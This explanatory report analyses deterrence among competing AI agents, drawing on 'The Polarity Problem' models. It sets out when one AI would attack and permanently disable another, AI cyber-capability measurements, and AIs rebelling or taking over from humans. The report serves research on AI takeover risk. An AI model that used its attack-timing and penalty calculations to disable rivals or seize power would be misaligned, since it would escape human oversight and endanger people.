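# Deterrence among competing AI agents and its effect on multipolar outcomes

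## Deterrence, failed attacks and the number of surviving AI powers

Deterrence means that a potential attacker holds back because it expects to suffer harm or fail to gain what it wants. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for states, especially those with nuclear weapons. In 2023 the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein applied a version of it to AI systems in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. If there are several powerful AI agents with different goals, would the expected harm from a failed attack keep them from attacking each other? Would more of them survive as a result, and would people be any better off?

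### Two agents, one slightly ahead

An AI agent is an AI system that makes and carries out its own plans in pursuit of goals. Suppose two agents, A and B, have conflicting goals, and A becomes capable of a serious attack a few weeks before B. Either can shut the other down permanently, for example by destroying every copy of it and seizing the machines it runs on, if it attacks before the other's defences are ready. If A attacks and succeeds, B is gone. If the attack fails, B can retaliate or refuse to deal with A again. If A does not attack, B remains a rival and may overtake it.

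An attack here is an action by one agent meant to disable another permanently, which excludes espionage and temporary sabotage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define it more narrowly, as an action that permanently disempowers its target unless the target has mounted a defence, so an attack on an undefended target cannot fail. This section uses the wider definition because it includes attempts that fail through bad luck or bad planning, and the number of surviving powers depends on what happens to an agent whose attack fails.

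The outcome is unipolar if one AI agent gains lasting control and no rival can resist it. It is multipolar if two or more agents survive and each can resist the others. If agent A refrains from attacking agent B, the outcome is multipolar for the time being, but the same is true if A attacks and fails, leaving B intact. The number of surviving agents therefore does not show whether deterrence worked.

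The concept of polarity comes from the study of states. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?*, Harold Lasswell and Morton Kaplan first formulated it in 1948 and 1957. Kenneth Waltz then used it most influentially in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he classified international systems by how capabilities are distributed, much as economists classify markets as monopolies, duopolies or oligopolies. Strictly, a system with two powers is bipolar, and a multipolar one has at least three. But some writers call any system with more than one centre of power multipolar, as Leo and Pablo (2021) note in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on polarity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein follow this looser usage, so they count an outcome in which both A and B survive as multipolar.

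Unipolarity among states is much milder than unipolarity among AIs, which is meant to be final. The Hoover Institution describes the former as a system with a single superpower whose military superiority is nearly unmatched. Other states survive under such a power, and some can still do it terrible harm, as Russia could with the nuclear arsenal it kept throughout the period of American dominance after 1991.

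The looser usage also makes no distinction between two agents and ten, and the difference may matter. In the experiments in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents built on large language models chose in each period between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Going from two agents to three raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some of that increase could arise simply because there were more agents who might attack. If each agent had a hypothetical, independent 10 per cent chance of attacking in a given period, war would break out 19 per cent of the time with two agents and 27 per cent with three, even though no agent had become more aggressive. Still, results for two agents may not hold for larger groups. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the related criticism that analyses of attack and defence in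 AI security usually consider only two adversaries, while real power and risk lie with many actors.

Two further terms come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An agent could have a decisive strategic advantage without forming a singleton if it never used that advantage.

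Bostrom illustrates how a modest lead might become decisive. In his example, one project is six months ahead of the next. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover" point, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the second project reaches even the crossover.

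A singleton could be an AI that has beaten its rivals, a world government, or a group of AI agents bound by an agreement none of them could break. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised development, distinguishes two routes to a unipolar outcome. In the first, AI companies work closely with a government or pass into its ownership. In the second, an AI escapes control and becomes a singleton. Deterrence among AI agents is mainly relevant to the second route.

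Whether any agent will ever hold a decisive advantage is disputed. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks power is more likely to be spread among several agents, because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware imposes physical limits and the gaps between competitors are narrow. This matters for deterrence because an agent with a decisive advantage can expect its attack to succeed, so a penalty for failure gives it almost no reason to hold back. The penalty can deter a leader that is far enough ahead to be tempted to attack but is not sure of winning.

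### What counts as deterrence

B deters A when A is able to attack, would otherwise have reason to, and holds back because of the consequences it expects. If A holds back only because it has no access to the networks B runs on, it has not been deterred, and it may become dangerous once it gains access. A has also not been deterred if its goals give it no reason to remove B. An observer sees no attack in any of these cases. To identify deterrence, the observer would need to know what A would do if B's threat disappeared, which is rarely possible to test.

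Deterrence also differs from defence. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder explained that deterrence works on an opponent's intentions before any attack, while defence limits the damage once deterrence has failed. The same safeguard can serve both purposes. If B keeps well-protected backup copies of itself, they help it survive an attack, and they may also persuade A not to attack, but only if A knows about them.

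Compellence is the economist Thomas Schelling's word for using threats to make someone act, or to make them stop something they are already doing. For example, A practises compellence if it threatens to destroy B unless B hands over half its computing power. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan of Columbia University distinguishes compellence from deterrence in two ways. Deterrence aims to uphold the status quo, while compellence aims to change it. Deterrence has also failed once someone uses force, whereas a compellent strategy can include limited force. She adds that this sharp distinction reflects a Western, and particularly American, way of thinking, and that Russian strategists treat the two as more of a continuum. AI agents that constantly probed each other's systems might not fit the sharp distinction very well either.

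Snyder also distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with a loss afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting. B practises denial when it patches its software and scatters its copies, which lowers A's estimate of its chance of success. B practises punishment when it lets A know that a failed attack will bring retaliation, which makes failure worse for A without changing that estimate. As Lonergan puts it, the effectiveness of a deterrent threat "is in the eye of the beholder", so both methods depend on what A believes.

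With only two agents, A and B, deterrence by punishment is weakened because B cannot retaliate if A's attack permanently disables it. A nuclear power, by contrast, may still have submarines at sea after a devastating first strike, so its attacker can expect retaliation even if the strike goes to plan. Unless a third party would step in, or B has arranged for retaliation to happen without it, A faces punishment only if its attack fails. The relevant quantity is therefore the failure penalty, which is how much worse off A would be after a failed attack than if it had not attacked.

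A threat alone is not enough to deter. Schelling argued, and Lonergan restates, that the target must also believe it will not be punished if it holds back. Otherwise it gains nothing by holding back. Suppose B threatens terrible retaliation for any attack, but A expects B to attack anyway as soon as B has caught up. A failed attack looks bad to A, but so does waiting, and A may decide to strike while it still has its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein account for this by including the risk of a later attack by the rival among the disadvantages of leaving it alone. Faster and more autonomous systems could make assurance harder to give. Lonergan, writing about military AI, warns that an adversary may doubt whether anyone can call off a punishment once the decision rests with an AI agent.

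### Three questions that come apart

Three claims each need their own support: that penalties deter attacks, that this deterrence allows several AI powers to survive, and that humans are safer when several survive.

A penalty may deter A from ever attacking B, but A can still outgrow B without attacking. A might buy up most of the new computing capacity and attract most of the paying work, until B could no longer resist if A turned on it. The outcome would then be unipolar even though A had never attacked B.

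People could still be in danger even if several powers survive. A and B might deter each other perfectly and keep a stable peace by dividing the world's electricity, land and industry between them, which could leave nothing for humans if neither has any use for us. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also raise the possibility that AI agents fight a long, inconclusive war in which humanity ends up as a "civilian casualty".

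If A attacks and B's defences hold, deterrence has failed but two powers remain. Even if only one agent survives, it might look after people very well if its goals match human interests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this, and put the chance that a unipolar outcome is safe at roughly the chance that the survivor is aligned, meaning that its values agree with those of humanity. They prefer several powers because they tentatively judge that outcome more likely to be safe, and they tell readers who think a single power safer to reverse every recommendation in the paper.

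### Where the question comes from

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drafted *The Polarity Problem* for a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the draft went online on 23 May 2023 with a request for comments. The Center's profile page for Goldstein lists no journal for the paper, though it marks another paper by both philosophers as published in *AI & Society*, so it is safest to treat *The Polarity Problem* as a working paper.

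They define the polarity problem as finding the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human capabilities) exists. They therefore set aside two ways humans might avoid this situation, by never building such systems or by detecting and disabling them.

They begin with a model of timing, in which the outcome depends on whether the later agent can prepare its defence before the first one strikes. They then let the agents weigh probabilities and payoffs, which leads to a proposal they call "costly failure". It would make failed attacks worse for the attacker, so that agents are less likely to attack. They count it among the measures they are more confident would favour a multipolar outcome without compromising human safety.

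Costly failure is broader than deterrence by punishment. Some costs of a failed attack are penalties that another agent must decide to impose, such as sanctions or retaliation. Others, such as the resources an attacker spends on the attempt, require no such decision. The loss of a profitable trading relationship is an intermediate case, close to what Lonergan calls deterrence by entanglement.

The proposal has a gap, though, because the models have only one round of actions, and each agent chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. For a threat to work, B has to communicate it to A beforehand and still be around later to carry it out. The models represent all of this with one number, the value A places on attacking and failing. Changing that number can show how a penalty would affect A's decision if A expected one, but nothing in the models would lead A to expect it.

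### Deterrence between states, and between AI and humans

Much of the writing on AI and deterrence concerns governments. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, have proposed that great powers deter one another's bids for superintelligence through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. In their account, the threatened party is a state, and AI is either what it is deterred from building or a tool for making threats. Lonergan, working in the same tradition, compares AI to electricity, as a technology that enables other capabilities, and discusses mostly existing systems. Among AI agents, however, the AI system itself weighs the threat and decides whether to attack, so findings about governments, with their strategic cultures and their leaders' misperceptions, may apply only in part.

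Two AI agents could deter each other and still go to war with humanity. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to argue that two standard causes of war, poor information about the other side and promises that neither side can trust, are especially likely in a war between AI and humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their timing model fits such a war. Disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack, and because humans are not in the race, there is no natural way to say how far they "lag" behind an AI.

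## Whether a later AI can defend itself in time

Between two AI agents, unlike between AI and humanity, it makes sense to ask how far one lags behind the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build their first model on that gap. In their Lag-Attack-Defense (LAD) model, the leader A prepares an attack while the laggard B prepares a defence, and B survives only if it finishes before A strikes. Four lengths of time describe the race:

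- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an agent comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of A's takeoff and the start of B's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

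An agent can complete its takeoff, in this sense, well before it is superintelligent. The model has no separate variables for computing power, intelligence or internet access, which matter only by changing these times. For example, if the first agents start without internet access, both attack and defence take longer.

### Why the laggard has to be quicker

Count the days from the start of A's takeoff. A can strike on day TT + AT. B starts LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. A's attack succeeds exactly when it comes first, which means TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, leaving:

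AT < LT + DT

Suppose A needs 30 days to prepare an attack and B is 20 days behind. B then has to complete its defence within 10 days of its own takeoff. In general, B must prepare its defence faster than A prepares its attack, by more than the length of B's lag. If B lags by more than 30 days, A strikes before B has finished its takeoff, so no defence can be quick enough.

If both agents have the same takeoff time and the other three times stay the same, a takeoff of one week leads to the same result as a takeoff of ten years. But if A took 100 days and B took 130, B's defence would come 30 days later, just as if B had started 30 days further behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an "alignment tax" as one reason the times might differ. An aligned system may be slightly less capable because it works under extra constraints. If B were the aligned agent, it would have even less time than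 its lag suggests.

The inequality settles the outcome only under eight assumptions:

- The leader either attacks or pursues other goals, and the laggard either defends or pursues other goals.
- The leader attacks and the laggard defends as soon as each is able to.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two agents.
- An attack succeeds if its target has not completed a defence, and otherwise fails.
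- There is only one round of actions.
- Each agent chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
- The agents cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions later in their paper. If the leader can choose whether to attack, its choice depends on what it expects to gain or lose. Allowing the laggard to attack helps it less than one might think, because the lag works against the attacker. B's attack on A succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, or if A never defends.

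With more than two agents, A has to complete its attack on each rival before that rival's defence is ready. Suppose every attack takes 40 days and every defence takes 30. Leaving out the takeoff time they share, a rival 20 days behind A has its defence ready on day 50, which is too late. A rival five days behind is ready on day 35 and survives. The outcome is therefore multipolar if even one rival is close enough. A would probably need more than 40 days, since it would have to divide its resources among several attacks.

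### The paper's examples

In one example, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51. B's defence is ready at 101, so A wins by one unit of time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then suppose that both agents have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer. AT rises to 150 and DT to 75, while LT stays at 51. B's defence is now ready at 126, well before the attack, and the outcome is multipolar.

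Scarcity helps B here because attacking takes longer than defending. The difference between the two times, originally 50, grows as both slow down, and B is safe once it exceeds the lag of 51, which requires a slowdown of just over 2 per cent. If defending took longer than attacking, slowing both down would never save B. The example also assumes that scarcity does not delay B's development. If the lag grew by 50 per cent as well, to 76.5, B would be ready at 151.5 and A would win again. Technology that speeds up both attack and defence would hurt B. If it halved the original times, A would strike at 50, before B had completed its takeoff.

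Since nobody knows the real times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. The simpler method needs only a judgement about how the three times rank from longest to shortest, and there are six possible orders. A succeeds whenever attack time is not the longest, because then either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. Their example is someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence time roughly half the attack time. The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates.

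| Order, longest first | Result of A's attack | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | succeeds | 0.70 |
| LT, DT, AT | succeeds | 0.20 |
| DT, AT, LT | succeeds | 0.01 |
| DT, LT, AT | succeeds | 0.01 |
| AT, LT, DT | depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| AT, DT, LT | depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the four orders in which A certainly succeeds add up to 0.92. A can also succeed when attack time is the longest, as in the example with 100, 50 and 51, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is between 0.92 and 1 given these inputs. Almost all of that probability comes from the belief that the lag is long.

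The other method gives each time a probability distribution. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the three times follow normal distributions, with means of 15 for the lag (LT), 30 for the attack time (AT) and 3 for the defence time (DT), and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. A wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the three times are independent, this quantity has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so A's chance of winning is about 0.003. With means of 60, 6 and 3 instead, A is practically certain to win.

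These results are so extreme largely because the standard deviations are small. If the means stay at 15, 30 and 3 but the standard deviations rise to a hypothetical 6, 10 and 2, the chance of a unipolar outcome increases from 0.003 to about 0.16. We should be uncertain enough about these times today to use even larger standard deviations.

### Whether attacking is quicker than defending

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research to argue provisionally that defence takes longer than attack. Scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns "zero days", software flaws that attackers can exploit because the developers and users don't know about them.

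Suppose a system has *n* flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *d*. The attacker can then expect to hold *a* × (*n* − *d*)/*n* flaws that the defender missed. With ten flaws and one discovery each, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws, because the two have probably found different ones. With five discoveries each, the figure rises to 2.5. With nine each it falls back to 0.9, and with ten each it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps for the invader to exploit but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

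In the cyber model, the two sides discover flaws independently and no new flaws appear. If both used similar automated tools, they might keep finding the same flaws, which would favour the defender. New flaws would favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which restates the argument, notes that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. But an AI agent that keeps rewriting its own software is not fixed, and could introduce flaws as fast as it removes them.

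OD-scaling also gives B less protection than it appears to, because Garfinkel and Dafoe compare what the two sides have found after both have finished searching, while in the LAD model A does not wait for B to finish. Suppose each agent finds one of ten flaws a day and A needs only one that B has not fixed. Even with no lag, A has a 90 per cent chance of holding such a flaw after one day, when B still has nine left to find. If both work ten times as fast, A has the same chance after a tenth of a day, and B still has nine left to find. Extra effort protects B only if B does enough of the defensive work before the race starts.

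In what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a defence head start, human engineers find and patch flaws before an agent has to defend itself. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2026. Partner organisations were already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix bugs before the AI company announced in April that the model could discover vulnerabilities autonomously. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

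Finding a flaw is only part of defending against it. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. The published fixes showed where the weaknesses were, and users were not protected until they installed the fixes. An AI agent might be able to update all its own copies at once, but it would also depend on data centres, networks and power supplies that other people have to patch.

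Attackers and defenders each have some advantages. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, but their attacks take time and have to get through every layer of defence. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that it makes no sense to call cyberspace as a whole offence-dominant, because the balance depends on the particular operation, the value each side places on it and how well each organisation manages complex technology. She attributes the apparent advantage of offence mostly to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

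Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Her policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), puts the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at less than three months and concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but to sabotage the centrifuges the attackers also had to know how those machines worked, and engineers often keep such knowledge in their heads. A's goal is also complex if it has to destroy every copy of B and take over the hardware, so AT could be much longer than the time needed to break into one of B's servers.

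Stuxnet is only one sabotage operation, which is limited evidence, and a review for the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) objects that it is probably an outlier. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* also disagrees with Slayton's general conclusion, and argues that attackers have had a systemwide advantage for decades. The two views may be compatible, since a well-run organisation can be hard to break into even if the internet as a whole is full of easy targets. Slayton's approach is better suited to the question that matters for B, which is whether it could survive as the single target of a very capable attacker. The answer would still depend on how much of B's defence relies on shared software and infrastructure.

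### What the 2026 measurements can stand in for

No one has measured LT, AT or DT for agents of the kind the model describes. The nearest available measure of a lag is how long a leading AI model stays ahead of the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

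Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024, so Astra's two-point lead was worth roughly seven weeks of progress. Two months later, Bogaart and colleagues scored a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. That was eight points above Astra's September score, or about six months of progress at the same rate.

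Larger gaps separate other groups of developers. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart 2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

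These figures are much too rough to plug into the inequality. The average gap between open and closed models was also eight points. At 15 points a year, that should be a lag of about six months, but Epoch measured four. The scores are uncertain too, since Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158 with a range from 155 to 166. There may also be no single lag, because Astra leads on mathematics while Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering. For an attack on another AI, the lag in hacking ability might matter more than the lag in either.

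Lag time (LT) runs from the start of one agent's takeoff to the start of another's, so it differs from the gap between their public release dates. In the model, an agent counts as released only when it pursues its goals autonomously, whether or not its developer intended that. A company's public release dates depend on safety tests, available computing power and commercial plans, so a developer could have a dangerous agent in its own data centre while its public products still trailed a rival's. The lag could widen suddenly if one developer made an unexpected leap, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to shrink as more developers compete and fill in the gaps between them.

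The best public evidence on attack capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) mainly measures how long a hacking task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because both completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

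AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview achieved this, with no new model release in between, which is another reason not to infer capabilities from release dates.

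AISI measures how long the tasks would take a person, so its results don't show attack time (AT), which is how long an AI would take to disable another AI for good. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the models began with a foothold inside. The results make it more plausible that AT will shrink quickly, but they include no comparable figure for DT. If the same models speed up defence as much as attack, B is still worse off, because its lag stays the same while both preparations get shorter.

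### When the faster agent only probably wins

The LAD model assumes that a defence works perfectly if it is ready in time and fails completely if it is even a day late. Real defences are usually partly effective. Economists who study conflict often use a contest success function, which gives the probability that one side wins based on each side's effort or resources. The LAD inequality is an extreme version in which this probability is always 0 or 1.

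Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two functions that could replace it. If C₁ is the computing power that A spends on the conflict and C₂ is what B spends, A's chance of success could depend on their ratio or on their difference:

Ratio form: C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

Difference form: 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

The numbers m and k determine how much an advantage in spending raises the chance of success. Suppose A spends three units and B spends two. In the ratio form, A has a 60 per cent chance of success if m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if m is 5. As m grows further, A's success becomes nearly certain. In the difference form with k equal to 1, A's chance is 73 per cent. If both then spend ten times as much, A's chance stays the same in the ratio form but rises to almost 100 per cent in the difference form.

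Chatbot rankings are an everyday example of the difference form. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,481 for OpenAI in March 2026. Under the usual Elo formula, borrowed from chess, a 22-point lead means that people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time. A lead can therefore make very little difference in a single contest, though votes on chatbot answers can't be used to predict who would win a cyberwar. Nobody knows what m or k would be for a fight between AI agents.

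The choice of function also affects how the leader's chance of winning changes over time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to stay constant or rise as long as capability grows at least linearly. That holds for the difference form, but not always for the ratio form. Suppose A and B each gain one unit of capability a month and B is two months behind. After four months A has four units and B has two, which gives A a 67 per cent chance in the ratio form with m equal to 1. After 20 months they have 20 and 18, and A's chance has fallen to 53 per cent. If capability doubled every month instead, A would always have four times as much as B, and its chance would stay at 80 per cent.

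In the simple LAD model, the shape of the takeoff matters only if it alters one of the three times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it can also change A's chance of winning once that chance depends on relative capability. Bostrom's example of a modest lead that becomes decisive as takeoff accelerates is then relevant again. A leader can also be well ahead and still unsure of success. With three units of capability against two and m equal to 1, A's attack would fail four times out of ten, and A would have to consider the possible consequences of each failure.

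## How large a penalty must be to stop an attack

In their second model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each agent maximises expected utility. The leader now weighs the consequences of failure before deciding whether to attack. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

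### When an attack is worth the risk

Let V be the value to A of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and N the value of not attacking. If p is A's own estimate of its chance of success, A attacks when:

pV + (1 − p)F > N

Suppose V is 100, N is 50 and F is 40, and A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of success. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, which is more than 50, so A attacks. If failure were worth −40, attacking would be worth only 44 and A would hold back. All the utilities in this section are illustrations, since nobody has measured such values for a real AI agent. The scale's zero and unit are also arbitrary, so A's decision depends on how the gap between N and F compares with the gap between V and N.

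Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect A to value victory far more than not attacking, since not attacking would leave its rival in place. They expect it to value failure less than not attacking, because a failed attack brings losses. If failure were no worse than not attacking, A would attack however small its chance of success. They conclude that we should almost always expect attackers to attack "unless there is a substantial penalty for attacking without achieving victory". They don't say how large the penalty must be, but we can work it out from the attack condition.

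### Why likely winners are hard to deter

With L as the failure penalty, F equals N − L, and A holds back when attacking is worth no more than N:

pV + (1 − p)(N − L) ≤ N

Rearranging gives the smallest penalty that deters:

L ≥ p(V − N)/(1 − p)

Here V − N is what A would gain by winning, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The penalty therefore has to be at least the gain multiplied by the odds. With V at 100 and N at 50, the gain is 50:

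| A's chance of success (p) | Odds of success | Penalty needed (L) | Value of failure (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 75 | −25 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 to 1 | 575 | −525 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4,950 | −4,900 |

Between the last two rows, A's chance of success rises by only seven percentage points, but the penalty needed to deter it becomes almost nine times as large. This is because A incurs the penalty only if it fails, and its chance of failing drops from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. The 0.92 figure comes from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, in which the leader expects a long lag. Deterring that leader would take a penalty at least 11.5 times as large as its potential gain from winning.

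Penalties for failure are therefore least effective against the attacks that are most likely to succeed. With only two agents this is unavoidable, because no one else can punish the winner. If other agents punished A whether it won or lost, the penalty would only have to reach p(V − N). At p = 0.99, that is 49.5 instead of 4,950.

An overconfident agent is also harder to deter, because p is A's own estimate of its chance of success. If A's real chance is 0.8, a penalty of 200 ought to stop it, but if A believes its chance is 0.99, it will attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what each agent knows about its opponents' capabilities, which could make A less confident. If that lowered A's estimate from 0.99 to 0.92, the penalty needed would fall from 4,950 to 575. They assume that a well-informed leader would be fairly confident. If better information would have shown A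 that B's defences were strong, keeping A ignorant would make an attack more likely.

A also has to allow for the possibility that B won't defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that B will almost always defend, since an undefended target is certain to lose if A attacks. But they assume that defending has almost no downside for B. Suppose defending lowers B's utility by two points, B values survival at 60 and disablement at 0, and its defence has an 8 per cent chance of being ready in time. If B thinks an attack is 90 per cent likely, defending gains it 0.9 × 0.08 × 60 = 4.3 points, which is more than the two it loses. If a heavy penalty on A persuades B that an attack is only 10 per cent likely, defending gains it about half a point, and B may choose not to defend. A's chance of success would then rise from 92 to 100 per cent. If A can guess that B won't defend, the penalty might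 therefore fail to deter it, because the penalty applies only when an attack fails.

### When there is a limit to what A can lose

The last column of the table assumes that failure can be arbitrarily bad, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank permanent disablement as every agent's worst outcome. If we give that outcome a value of 0, F cannot fall below 0 and the penalty cannot exceed N. Even the harshest punishment then deters A only if N is at least pV, so p can be at most N/V.

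If a successful attack is worth 100 to A (V) and not attacking is worth 50 (N), punishment can deter A only if the attack's chance of success (p) is no more than 50 per cent. At p = 0.92, deterrence would require a penalty of 575, as the table shows, but A has only 50 to lose. If N rises to 95, punishment can deter A when the chance of success is as high as 95 per cent.

An agent that expects little from peace is hard to deter. If N is 10, the threat of destruction works only if A's chance of success is 10 per cent or less. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* examines a related problem, in which an agent may have to stop operating once its resources run out. This constraint can make a rational agent either more or less willing to take risks, so sanctions that impoverish a rival might make it more dangerous.

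Whether a penalty must reach some minimum size to stop an attack depends on how the agent values its resources. An appendix to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studies language-model agents in a game of shared risk, compares a certain 20 units of money with a gamble that pays 40 or nothing. It assumes constant relative risk aversion, meaning that the agent's attitude to risk depends on the fraction of its wealth at stake. If the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, the player prefers the certain 20 when its coefficient of risk aversion is at least 0.85. At that level, 20 units are worth about 90 per cent as much to the player as 40. If the coefficient is 1 or more, having nothing is infinitely bad for the player, so it refuses any gamble that might leave it with nothing. If such an agent would lose everything in a failed attack, it would attack only if it were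 certain to win.

### Making coexistence worth more

A receives the coexistence payoff N if it holds back and B leaves it in peace, but it receives the failure payoff F only if it attacks and fails. Since an attack fails with probability 1 − p, raising N by one point deters A as much as lowering F by 1/(1 − p) points. That is 2 points at p = 0.5, 12.5 at p = 0.92 and 100 at p = 0.99.

Trade can improve coexistence and also give an agent more to lose from a failed attack. Suppose a failed attack carries no penalty, and A then begins trade with B that is worth 20 points to A and would end if A attacked. The value of coexistence, N, rises from 50 to 70, while the value of a failed attack, F, stays at 50. A now holds back as long as its chance of success is 40 per cent or less. If N stayed at 50 and a failed attack took 20 points from A, A would hold back only up to 29 per cent. Kirk-Giannini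 and Goldstein count trade as a form of costly failure, although much of its effect here comes from making peace more attractive.

Another proposal is to "reduce incentives" by changing what the agents want. One way is to give an agent a bounded utility function, which has a maximum that no outcome can exceed. If A can reach 95 per cent of its maximum while sharing the world with B, disabling B can add at most 5 per cent of that maximum. A bound isn't enough by itself, though. If A needs most of the world's computing power to get close to its maximum, it could still gain a lot by disabling a rival that uses half the world's supply.

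*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the idea a precise form. It deals with AIs that might rebel against humans, and recommends training them to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with this utility function for wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $300 has a utility of 0.95, and no amount of money has a utility of 1. Forethought compares an AI with these preferences, called a CARA agent, with one that values every extra dollar equally. If both have a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer the second AI more than half the universe to keep it from trying. The CARA agent would settle for $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that the humans would pay.

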